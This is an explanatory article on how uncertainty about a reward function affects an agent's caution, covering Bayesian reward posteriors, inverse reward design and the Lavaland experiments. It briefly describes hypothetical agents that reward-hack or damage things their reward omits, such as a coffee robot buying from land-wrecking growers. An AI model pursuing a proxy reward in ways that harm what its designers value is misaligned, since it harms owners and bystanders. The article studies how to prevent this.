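# How Uncertainty About the Reward Makes an Agent Cautious, and When It Does Not

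## An agent that does not know its reward function

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns to act so as to collect as much reward as it can. A designer sets the agent's task by writing a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation the agent might be in. In a narrow domain, the numbers can match what the designer cares about. In chess, for example, 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position captures what a player wants (Van Roy, 2025, *Reward Learning*, university lecture notes). Outside such domains, the designer rewards only what she thinks of, and an agent that takes her numbers literally has no reason to protect anything she forgot.

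*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that must drive to a target. Alice expects lawns and dirt paths, so her reward function favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never gave a value. Its terrain detector returns a meaningless reading for lava, and the robot may well drive in. The reward function Alice wrote is the *specified reward*. The *true reward* captures what she wants, including a heavy penalty for lava, and the robot cannot observe it.

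An agent tends to neglect or damage the valued things its reward leaves out. Most of what people value draws on shared resources such as money, time and space, so the agent takes resources from the things it gets no credit for and spends them on the things it does. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in the doctoral dissertation *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, shows that when resources are shared and each valued thing brings diminishing returns, an agent that optimises any fixed, incomplete reward eventually drives the missing items to their minimum. In one example, a coffee robot's reward covers only the quality of the drinks. To free up money for better brewing equipment, the robot buys beans from black-market growers who wreck the land, and the owner ends up worse off because the slight gain in flavour is not worth the damage. The robot follows the reward it was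 given, and because it cannot see the true reward, it cannot tell how the two differ.

Even a small error in the reward can lead to a bad policy. Van Roy describes a problem with three states, in which the agent must pass through a state with reward −1 to reach a rare prize worth *M*. Suppose the designer gives that state a reward of *M*/20 because it leads to the prize. If the prize is large and rare enough, the best policy under the designer's reward is to stay in that state, which earns −1 per period under the true reward, the lowest of any policy.

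One response is to build agents that treat the true reward as unknown. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that a machine's uncertainty about its objective leads to behaviour that is "more robust, controllable, and deferential". King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and a genie with this kind of uncertainty could have asked whether he meant his food as well. Some agents that are unsure of their reward avoid drastic actions without being told to, but others that are equally unsure take them.

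### States, policies and rewards

The standard model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$, and a reward function $r(s, a)$. The transition rule gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

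A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. To compare policies, the agent adds up the rewards each one can expect to collect, and counts later rewards for less. This sum is the discounted return, and the best policy is the one that maximises its expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $t$ is the time step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 received two steps from now counts as 8.1.

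Much of the work on unknown rewards assumes that the reward is linear in features. A feature is a measurable property of a state or of a whole course of action, such as the number of grass squares a robot crosses. If $\phi$ is the list of feature values and $w$ a list of weights, one for each feature, then

$$r = w^{\top}\phi = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots$$

The agent can measure the features. What it does not know is the weights, so uncertainty about the reward becomes uncertainty about $w$.

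A side effect is a change the agent causes that the specified reward does not cover. With a linear reward, it is a change in something the designer gave no weight, often because she never defined a feature for it. An action is irreversible if it takes the agent from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ from which no policy can return it to $s$. Neither is bad in itself. A robot that leaves tracks on a gravel path has a side effect nobody minds, and burning a used bus ticket is irreversible but harmless. An agent is dangerous when it does harm that is not reflected in its reward and that no later correction can repair. In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, gives the example of a vase that breaks when carelessly nudged and cannot be put back together.

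### The desk example

A small decision problem makes these terms concrete. A robot has to clear a desk that holds a stack of papers, and it can either shred the stack or put it in a box. The papers may be junk, or they may matter to the owner. The robot cannot tell which, and gives junk a probability of $p$. The payoffs, in arbitrary units, are these:

| Action | True reward if the papers are junk (probability $p$) | True reward if the papers matter (probability $1-p$) | Specified reward |
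|---|---|---|---|
| Shred | +10 | −40 | +10 |
| Box | +4 | +4 | +4 |

The designer was thinking of old printouts when she wrote the specified reward, so it scores all paper as junk. A robot that takes this reward literally shreds the papers, because shredding scores 10 and boxing scores 4. Shredding earns 6 more than boxing if the papers are junk and 44 less if they matter.

In the notation above, the problem has two features: whether the robot shreds and whether it boxes. The true weights are $(10, 4)$ if the papers are junk and $(-40, 4)$ if they matter, and the designer wrote down $(10, 4)$. The robot is unsure only of the weight on shredding, and the single number $p$ describes its belief about that weight. The side effect is the loss of whatever was on the papers. Shredding is irreversible, but if the robot boxes the stack, it can still take it out and shred it tomorrow.

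### Learning from what people do

An agent that treats its reward as unknown starts with a prior, a probability distribution $P(r)$ over the reward functions that might be the true one. It uses Bayes' rule to update the prior on the evidence it observes, which gives the reward posterior. In the desk example there are only two candidate rewards, so the prior and the posterior are each a single value of $p$.

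The update needs a link between the evidence and the reward, and observation alone does not supply one. As Hadfield-Menell points out, an agent with unlimited data can learn how the physical world behaves, but it cannot learn a person's goal without some assumption about how goals show up in behaviour. The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational: they tend to choose what is better for them, and they make mistakes, mostly when the options are close. The name for this model is Boltzmann rationality. If a person picks an option $c$ from a set of options $C$, and her true reward is $r$, the model gives her choice the probability

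$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliable the agent takes her to be. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes ever closer to always choosing the best option. The agent then multiplies this probability by the prior and rescales, so that the results add up to one:

$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

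Suppose the robot at the desk begins with $p = 0.9$ and then sees the owner box a second stack, which it knows is the same kind as the first. With $\beta = 1$, an owner whose papers were junk would box them only about once in 400 times, so the observation is strong evidence that they matter, and $p$ falls to 0.02. With $\beta = 0.1$, she would box junk 35% of the time, and $p$ falls only to 0.76. With $\beta = 0$, her choice carries no information, and $p$ stays at 0.9. How much the robot learns from the same act therefore depends on the value of $\beta$ that its builders chose.

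*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that many kinds of behaviour fit this formula. A person who compares two robot movements chooses between two options, and a person who demonstrates a task chooses among all the ways she could have done it. When she switches a robot off, she chooses that over letting it carry on, which is evidence that what it was about to do had a low reward. Even writing a reward function is a choice among the functions she could have written. The agent often has to guess what the alternatives were, and if it guesses wrong, it draws the wrong conclusion. Jeon and colleagues also justify the formula. They assume that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best reward, and show that the Boltzmann model is the distribution that assumes least beyond that. A wider margin corresponds to a lower $\beta$.

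*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models as an alternative to Boltzmann rationality. In these models, which are common in marketing research, people choose the best option according to values that fluctuate at random. Boltzmann rationality is still the standard, including for training language models on human comparisons, and most methods use one fixed $\beta$ for all the feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying $\beta$ from one comparison to the next, so that judgements likely to be biased count for less.

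### When the learning stops

In two-phase reward learning, the agent first learns a reward and then acts on it. In the first phase, a person who knows what she wants gives demonstrations, comparisons or other feedback, which the agent uses to form a posterior over rewards. In the second phase, the agent acts alone and gets no further evidence, so its uncertainty about the reward stays the same. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call these the learning phase and the deployment phase.

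In an assistance game, which the same 2016 paper calls cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent can keep learning about the reward as it acts, until the game ends. The human and the agent share one reward function with an unknown parameter $\theta$. Both know the prior over $\theta$, but only the human knows its actual value, and the agent has to infer it from what she does. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses the same division of knowledge in an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible values of $\theta$. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version in which the human's preference can change from one round to the next, so even an agent that had worked out $\theta$ would have to keep watching her.

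### Where caution can come from

None of this yet makes the robot careful with the papers. An agent that maximises expected reward averages over the reward functions it considers possible. That average is itself a reward function, and the agent pursues it as it would any other. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small grid world in which an agent has seen one demonstration and knows nothing about the reward of one tile. When the agent plans for the mean of its posterior, it values the short cut across that tile at 8.0 and the way round at 5.2, so it takes the short cut.

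Uncertainty alone does not make the agent cautious, but three additional factors can. A risk-averse agent judges each action by its outcomes under the worse rewards in the posterior, so the −40 can lead it to box the papers even when shredding is better on average. An agent that expects to learn more before it has to commit has a reason to box the papers now, because it can still shred them later if they turn out to be junk. Evidence that the papers matter, such as seeing the owner box a similar stack, lowers $p$ and therefore the average reward for shredding, so even an agent that is not risk-averse and does not expect to learn more may box them.

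## Averaging over possible rewards adds no caution

Planning for the best average result over a reward posterior is the same as planning for the posterior's mean reward, however wide the posterior is. The proof is short, and it shows which assumptions a designer must drop before uncertainty about the reward can make an agent careful.

### The proof

Take any policy $\pi$ and a fixed starting state. To find the policy's expected return under one reward function, multiply the reward for each action in each state by how often the policy is likely to take that action there, and add up the results. Let $u_\pi(s,a)$ be that expected number of times, with later times discounted by $\gamma$. Then

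$$V_\pi(r) = \sum_{s,a} u_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

The numbers $u_\pi(s,a)$ depend on the policy and the transition rule, but not on the reward. A robot that follows a given policy behaves the same way whether or not the papers on the desk are junk.

Now let the agent hold a posterior over $r$, and write $\bar r(s,a)$ for the average reward that the posterior gives to action $a$ in state $s$. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, a property called linearity of expectation, so

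$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[V_\pi(r)\right] = \sum_{s,a} u_\pi(s,a)\, \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[r(s,a)\right] = V_\pi(\bar r)$$

The left side is the policy's return averaged over all the rewards the agent considers possible. The right side is its return in an ordinary problem where the reward is known to be $\bar r$. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the same policy maximizes both. If the reward is linear in features, the agent needs only the average weight on each feature.

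The algebra is the same wherever the distribution over rewards comes from. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) mentions a prior carried over from earlier tasks, a posterior inferred from demonstrations, and a posterior inferred from a reward that a designer wrote.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved the result in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* because it makes planning easier. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, and their method infers a probability distribution over reward functions. Searching directly for the policy that does best on average across that distribution is hard, but planning for one known reward is routine, so their agent samples rewards from the posterior, averages them and plans for the average. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the averaged reward was closer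 to the expert's than the reward found by an earlier method that looks for a single reward to explain the behaviour, and the resulting policies lost less value. This suggests that planning for the mean reward works well on average.

Their theorem is about loss, which is how far a policy's return falls short of the best policy's return under the true reward. Minimizing expected loss adds no caution either, because the best achievable return under each reward does not depend on what the agent chooses. The policy with the smallest expected loss is therefore the one with the highest expected return.

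Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for a family of ways to combine the losses from different starting states, but the proof works only when the losses are added. Suppose there are two starting states, and a policy loses 2 at one and nothing at the other, with either state equally likely to be the one with the loss. Its average loss per state is 1, and its largest loss is always 2. A policy that always loses 1.1 at both states has a higher average loss but a smaller largest loss. An agent that minimises the largest loss would prefer the second policy, so it is no longer simply averaging.

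Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write in the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* that maximising expected reward is the most straightforward way to use a posterior over rewards, but that it "will ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". Their robot instead plans for the worst reward in a sample from the posterior.

### The robot at the desk

In the desk example, where $p$ is the probability that the papers are junk, the average value of shredding is

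$$10p - 40(1-p) = 50p - 40$$

Boxing is worth 4 either way. The robot shreds when $50p - 40 > 4$, which means when $p$ is above 0.88.

At $p = 0.9$, shredding is worth 5 on average, so the robot shreds. A second robot has the same $p$ but much higher stakes. Shredding earns it 110 if the papers are junk and −940 if they matter. The average is still $99 - 94 = 5$, but the standard deviation of the payoff, a measure of its spread, is 315 instead of 15. The second robot also shreds, as does a third that is certain shredding is worth exactly 5, so you can't tell the three apart from their choices alone.

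The same arithmetic can lead an agent to act against the behaviour it learned from. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning (2016)*, a survey, reports Choi and Kim's finding that the best policy for the posterior mean can be inconsistent with what the expert did, because the mean includes the many rewards that fit the demonstrations badly. Suppose the robot starts at $p = 0.97$ and sees the owner box an identical stack. If it assumes she is quite unreliable ($\beta = 0.1$), $p$ falls only to 0.92, and the robot shreds the kind of papers it has just watched her keep. This is the right choice on average given its beliefs, so any fault lies in the prior or in the value of $\beta$.

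### Why it can still look careful

A robot that is 80% sure the papers are junk will box them because, compared with boxing, shredding gains 6 if they are junk and loses 44 if they are not. The average value of shredding at $p = 0.8$ is 0, and a robot that knew for certain that shredding was worth 0 would also box the papers, so the uncertainty itself adds no caution.

Mean-reward planning does take account of stakes, unlike some simpler methods, such as planning for the single most probable reward. At the desk, the junk reward becomes the most probable once $p$ passes 0.5, so a robot using that method would shred at 51%, with an average loss of 14.5. A mean-reward planner would still box at 51%.

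Brown and colleagues compare a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road with a robot vacuum that encounters an unfamiliar floor pattern. They argue that the car should treat the object as a hazard, while the vacuum faces much less risk. A mean-reward planner can get both cases right if its posterior assigns a realistic probability and size to the harm from a collision. The car loses little by slowing down and a great deal in a collision, so slowing down has the higher average reward.

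When the large payoff comes from acting, averaging favours boldness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the stack is confidential records that the owner badly needs destroyed. Shredding has a reward of 400 if it is and −10 if it is not. The average is $40 - 9 = 31$, so the robot shreds, although it is 90% sure that shredding is a mistake. Brown and colleagues describe risk-neutral agents as prone to behaviour that is "overly optimistic in the face of uncertainty".

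Averaging also gives no protection where there is no evidence about the reward. In the example of Alice's robot, the world she designed for provides no evidence about the value of lava, so the robot's beliefs about lava are the same as its prior. If that prior is symmetric around zero, the mean reward for lava is zero. The robot then crosses lava as readily as neutral ground, even if its prior includes values of plus or minus a million.

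### The scale of each candidate reward

An average of reward functions also depends on their units. Multiplying a reward function by ten doesn't change which policy is best for it. If the papers matter, boxing beats shredding whether the rewards are −40 for shredding and 4 for boxing, or −400 and 40. But the second version has ten times the weight in the mean, so the robot now shreds only when $p$ exceeds 0.99.

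Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem when they tried to bound how much a learned policy could lose. Rescaling the weights could make the loss any size at all. They adopted a common convention, which is to rescale every candidate so that the absolute values of its weights add up to 1. Another convention gives every candidate the same variance across the available actions. Each leads to a different robot:

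| How the two candidate rewards are scaled | Shredding minus boxing, if junk | Shredding minus boxing, if the papers matter | Robot shreds when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | +6 | −44 | 0.88 |
| "Papers matter" reward times ten | +6 | −440 | 0.99 |
| "Junk" reward times ten | +60 | −44 | 0.42 |
| Absolute weights add up to 1 | +0.43 | −1 | 0.70 |
| Equal variance across the two actions | +2 | −2 | 0.50 |

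The equal-variance rule removes any difference in stakes between the candidate rewards, so the robot follows whichever is more probable.

Rescaling the candidate rewards can change the agent's choice only if it changes their scale relative to one another. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number therefore has no effect, and neither does rescaling their mean, as Ramachandran and Amir note. Adding a constant to one candidate also leaves the choice unchanged if every course of action lasts equally long, because the constant changes the value of every option by the same amount.

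Boutilier (2003) raised the issue for agents that make decisions on a user's behalf. If such an agent averages over the utility functions the user might have, its decisions depend on exactly how it represents each function. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) addresses a harder form of the problem, in which agents divide their belief between ethical theories. In its version of the trolley problem, an agent can divert a runaway trolley from a group of people to a single bystander. Utilitarianism counts the people harmed, while a rule-based theory gives −1 for diverting the trolley and 0 for doing nothing. With five people on the track, the averaging agent diverts the trolley once its belief in utilitarianism passes 20%. When Ecoffet and Lehman changed the −1 to −10, the rule-based theory's preferences stayed the same, but the threshold rose to 71%.

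They propose equalising variance as one remedy, with the variance averaged over all the situations the agent may meet. A theory can then still have more influence in situations where more is at stake, which would be impossible if the variance were equalised separately in each situation. However, when they added a "doomsday" option that neither theory would ever choose, the agent stopped diverting the trolley in many cases where it had done so before. The extra option had increased the variance of utilitarianism's values, so equalising the variance reduced that theory's influence on the remaining choices.

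The agent may not be able to infer the reward's scale from behaviour alone either. In the Boltzmann model the reward appears only multiplied by $\beta$, so a reliable person with mild preferences and an unreliable one with strong preferences make the same choices with the same probabilities. The agent can tell them apart only if its builders fix $\beta$ in advance.

Ecoffet and Lehman also mention asking people what to do under uncertainty and inferring the common scale from their answers. This works better for the desk than for rival ethical theories, because both candidate rewards describe the same owner. If she says she would be indifferent between shredding and boxing a stack that is 88% likely to be junk, her answer sets the ratio at 44 to 6, and the robot doesn't need a convention.

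### What the result assumes

The equivalence assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a policy only by its average return. *Policy Learning with Confidence (2025)* compares risk-neutral and risk-averse decision makers who are uncertain how well each policy would do. A risk-neutral one applies no penalty for uncertainty, while one kind of risk-averse decision maker maximises the mean minus $\lambda/2$ times the variance, where $\lambda$ measures risk aversion. At $p = 0.9$ the variance of shredding is 225, so any $\lambda$ above about 0.009 makes the robot box the papers. Planning for the worst rewards in the posterior is also risk-averse, so it drops the assumption of risk neutrality too.

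The proof also assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward before it finishes acting, so $u_\pi(s,a)$ is the same under every candidate reward. If the robot can ask the owner first and shred the papers only if she says they are junk, it shreds them under one candidate and boxes them under the other. Because its actions now depend on the true reward, the mean reward no longer determines the value of its policy. An agent that expects to learn more about the reward therefore has a reason to keep its options open, but it loses that reason once it stops learning.

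Finally, the result takes the posterior as fixed. It compares agents whose beliefs have the same mean, but new evidence can still move that mean before the agent plans. That evidence could be a reward that a designer wrote for one setting, or the state in which people have left a room.

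## Inverse reward design: treating the written reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward function, watches what the robot does in the environments she has in mind, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour looks right. The final reward is good evidence that she likes the robot's behaviour in those environments, but it is no evidence about environments she never tried. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based a method called inverse reward design on this idea. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about the true reward, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer wrote it for.

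Alice's reward gave lava no weight. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same driving on her lawns and dirt paths, so the robot stays unsure whether she wants it to avoid lava. It can be fairly sure about grass, because Alice watched it drive near grass. A reward that favoured grass would have sent it across the lawn in front of her, and she would have changed the reward.

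People interpret speech in a similar way. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners conclude that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Inverse reward design treats the designer as the speaker, and the other reward functions she could have written as the other things she could have said.

### The designer model

The model is the Boltzmann formula from the first section, with reward functions as the options. Write $\tilde w$ for the weights the designer specified, $w$ for a candidate for the true weights, and $\tilde M$ for the training environment, which has states, actions and transitions but no reward. Then

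$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right), \qquad \tilde\phi = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run, and $\tilde\phi$ lists the feature totals that a robot pursuing $\tilde w$ would collect on average in training. The product $w^{\top}\tilde\phi$ is therefore the expected true reward of that behaviour. The designer is more likely to write a reward that leads to a higher expected true reward, and $\beta$ now measures how good she is at writing rewards.

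The formula depends on the specified weights only through the behaviour they cause. Jeon and colleagues likewise map each reward function a designer could write to the trajectories it would produce.

Bayes' rule turns the model round:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_{w'}\right)dw'$$

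The integral is the normalising constant, which makes the designer's choice probabilities add up to one. It runs over every reward $w'$ that the designer could have written, and $\phi_{w'}$ lists the feature totals that $w'$ would have produced in training.

### Three candidate weights for lava

Suppose the robot considers three candidates for the true reward. They differ only in the reward for lava, which is −10, 0 or +10, and the robot initially gives each a probability of one third. Every square the robot enters also adds a reward of −1. The robot must choose between a short route of five squares, one of them lava, and a long route of nine dirt squares.

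| Route | Lava weight −10 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, through lava | −15 | −5 | +5 | −5 | −15 |
| Long, on dirt | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

Alice's training environment had no lava, so every trajectory in it has a lava count of zero, and all three candidates agree on each trajectory's reward. The reward she wrote was therefore equally likely under each candidate, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the posterior is the same as the prior.

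The mean lava weight is 0. A mean-reward planner scores the lava route at −5 and the detour at −9, so it drives through the lava, as a robot that took Alice's reward literally would. A planner that judges each route by the worst reward in the posterior scores the lava route at −15 and the detour at −9, so it takes the detour. The inference alone does not keep the robot out of the lava, but a risk-averse planner can use it to identify which weights to distrust.

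The same written reward would be much stronger evidence if Alice had seen lava in training. Suppose she trained the robot on the map in the table, could write any of the three weights, and had a $\beta$ of 1. If she wrote −10, she saw the robot go around the lava, and the posterior probability of −10 is 99%. If she wrote 0, she saw it drive through the lava and kept the weight anyway, so the probability of −10 falls from 33% to 0.2%. The rest is split almost evenly between 0 and +10, because both weights send the robot down the short route.

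The example also shows why the formula needs $\tilde Z(w)$. Without it, a drive through the lava would put more than 99.9% of the probability on +10, because that candidate gives the drive the highest score. Dividing by $\tilde Z(w)$ corrects for this by accounting for how well the other rewards Alice could have written would have done under the same candidate. The division also cancels the effect of adding a fixed amount to a feature's total in every training trajectory, so the posterior stays the same.

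### The cost of the normalising constant

Posterior samplers usually compare two candidates at a time, so any factor the candidates share cancels. $\tilde Z(w)$ varies with the candidate, so it stays in the comparison. Computing it exactly means going through every reward the designer could have written and solving a planning problem for each to find how the robot would have behaved in training. Statisticians call a posterior with this kind of constant doubly intractable.

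Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the constant in two ways. One is to draw a finite sample of rewards $w_0, \dots, w_{N-1}$ and add up their terms:

$$\hat Z(w) = \exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_w\right) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_i\right)$$

Adding the first term, for the behaviour that $w$ itself would produce, improved the results in "Inverse Reward Design". This is probably because a random sample can miss all the behaviour that is good under $w$, which makes the constant too small and $w$ too probable. The paper prints the term without the exponential, apparently by mistake.

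The other approximation sums over trajectories instead of rewards:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp\left(w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\right)d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

This is the constant from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method, and it gives $\beta$ a concrete meaning. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the specified reward, then updates its beliefs as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour $\beta$ times. The more it trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it imagines. On the map with lava, where Alice wrote −10, one imagined demonstration of the long route gives −10 a probability of 98%, close to the 99% from the exact calculation.

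### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world in which a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The true reward is Alice's and includes her penalty for lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, so the ratio of dirt to grass stayed the same and lava was the only new terrain.

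In the *side effects* condition, the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain, including lava, but the training map gave no evidence about the lava weight. In the *reward hacking* condition, it had two sensors, each with its own features for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agreed in training, but in the test, one read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. A reward that relied on the second sensor would therefore lead the robot into lava.

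The remaining two conditions gave the robot no feature for lava. Each square produced a list of 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the *raw observations* condition, she took 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains and fitted a linear reward to the 50 numbers. In the *classifier features* condition, she built a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and gave each label its intended reward. The classifier had no label for lava, so it always labelled lava as one of the three familiar terrains.

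The experimenters compared a robot that followed the specified reward literally with robots that used inverse reward design, one for each approximation of the constant. All the inverse-reward-design robots used worst-case planning. The experimenters measured the share of test runs in which each robot touched lava.

Inverse reward design reduced that share in the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions. When the sensors disagreed, the robot headed for a target that both identified. The method also worked on raw observations, although neither the designer nor the robot had a concept of lava. Three familiar terrains cannot determine all 50 weights, so many linear rewards match the designer's on dirt, grass and targets but differ widely on lava. Some penalise lava heavily, so a worst-case planner avoids it.

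All the robots did worse with classifier features. The classifier labels each square separately, so it is quite likely to label at least one lava square as a target, and the literal robot then drives towards that square. Inverse reward design did worse because its inference was harder. The training behaviour came from a robot that planned on classified terrain, but the candidate rewards were linear in the raw numbers. The inference had to find a linear reward that reproduced the behaviour before it could work out which weights the behaviour left open. Finding a match is much easier when the reward is written directly on the raw numbers.

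These results show that the method can keep a robot away from terrain its designer forgot, but the measure counts only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their planner after an internal comparison on the side-effects and reward-hacking features, so they tested the method with a planner that suited the domain. They acknowledge that the same caution would also keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold.

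### Conditions the method depends on

Inverse reward design can find the true reward only if the prior includes it, or something close to it. The original version considers only rewards that are linear in the features, so a weighted sum of the features must be able to express what the designer wants. If the robot described each square by the red, green and blue values of its colour, probably no weighted sum of the three would rank the terrains correctly. The true reward would then be missing from the candidates, and more evidence would not help the robot find it.

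The method also follows the Boltzmann model in assuming that designers' errors are random and that worse errors are rarer. Real designers may share systematic blind spots, which the method would wrongly treat as preferences. Finally, the robot has to solve planning problems as part of the inference, which is feasible on a small grid but a bottleneck in more complicated environments. Later work has dealt with some of these difficulties better than others.

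### Easier questions for the designer

The Lavaland experiments used simulated designers, but Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) tested the idea with people in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Participants wrote a separate reward for each training environment instead of tuning one reward until it worked in all of them. The method treated each reward as independent evidence and multiplied the likelihoods. Across a grid-world task and a robot-arm task, people finished in 51.4% less time on average, and the resulting behaviour had 69.8% less regret (another name for loss) in new environments. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. Ratner and colleagues planned for the posterior mean, so these gains came from better inference about the reward, not from caution.

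Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, changed what the designer is asked. In their example, Alice is training an assistant to buy plane tickets. She adjusts its reward until it picks the best flight, which is cheap and nonstop. Because the assistant never wrongly picks an overnight flight, she forgets to account for her dislike of them. From her final reward, inverse reward design can learn only which flight was best. The active version asks her to choose between two rewards that would both miss the best flight, one buying a \$6 overnight flight and the other an \$8 daytime flight. Her choice helps show how much she minds flying overnight.

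Small questions also make the normalising constant quick to compute, because the sum covers only the few rewards on offer. The method does all its planning, for a fixed pool of rewards, before the designer starts answering. In simulations, small questions chosen at random led to lower regret than the original method after as few as five answers. Questions about linear rewards were enough to recover a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features, provided that the candidates included such rewards. However, Mindermann and colleagues simulated the answers with the same designer model that the inference assumed, so the experiments did not test what happens when that model is wrong.

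The active version still cannot learn the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment, so it would learn as little about lava as the original. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) addresses this by choosing environments instead of rewards. After each revision, the method updates the posterior, looks for the environment with the highest expected information gain about the true reward, and asks the designer for a reward that works there. In a simplified driving task, it often found environments where the current reward failed in ways a standard safety check would miss, such as a car only just avoiding a collision. Rewards that fourteen robotics experts wrote with the method led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than rewards written for random environments or ones that looked difficult.

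This helps with lava only if lava is in the pool of environments that the method searches. He and Dragan point out that a robot may fail in unexpected ways if it later meets conditions very different from that pool. Their method also needs a great deal of planning, because each round involves a separate planning problem for every pairing of a sampled reward with an environment under consideration. They solved these problems in large batches, which worked because their driving simulator was simple and differentiable.

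*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) allows new features to appear after the robot is in use. The method groups the environments a robot meets into batches, asks the designer about each batch, and carries the posterior over to the next. The robot plans cautiously while it learns. In a simulated grid world, the active method of Mindermann and colleagues came close to the best policy after about 50 questions but never identified the reward exactly. The batch method identified it after 10 to 30 updates, depending on the size and number of the batches, and after about 40 when each batch introduced new features. The designer has to answer every question separately for each environment in the batch, so the method saves more computation than designer time.

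### Evidence that conflicts

A designer may give the robot two rewards that conflict, or a written reward that conflicts with her behaviour. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, point out that ordinary Bayesian updating fails if the conflict comes from a wrong model of her behaviour. Every candidate reward then fits at least one of the two sources badly, and the most probable candidate after updating may be one that neither source supports.

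Multitask inverse reward design takes two rewards, mixes in varying proportions the behaviours they would produce, and finds a reward that would explain each mixture. Under the true reward, following any reward in the resulting posterior is at least as good as following the worse of the original two.

The method still requires an assumption about how reliable its source rewards are. In one test, a kitchen robot had one reward that strongly favoured cake and another that strongly favoured toast. Both mildly favoured pasta. Multitask inverse reward design assumed that either cake or toast was right, so the robot made dough, which both need. A broader variant allowed for errors in each weight separately, so it included rewards under which pasta was best. With this variant, the robot left the flour alone, because dough cannot become pasta. A broader posterior is more likely to contain the true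 reward, but it gives the robot less guidance.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method that does not need a posterior. It trains a policy against the set of possible proxy rewards that correlate closely enough with the true reward. This requires an assumption about how closely the proxies follow the true reward, but no model of how a designer makes mistakes.

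### Reward posteriors for language models

Recent work on language models keeps a distribution over rewards but infers it from behaviour instead of from a written reward. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses variational inference, which approximates the posterior by fitting a simpler distribution as close to it as possible.

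Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use the same technique to infer the reward a fine-tuned model is pursuing. For each prompt, they compare a response from a model trained to avoid toxic language with one from the original model, and assume that the first probably has the higher reward. They treat each response as a single decision, so the inference involves no planning, and with only two options the normalising constant has two terms. This removes the main computational obstacle, and they ran the method on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The reward is still a linear function of features, which they take from the language model's internal representations.

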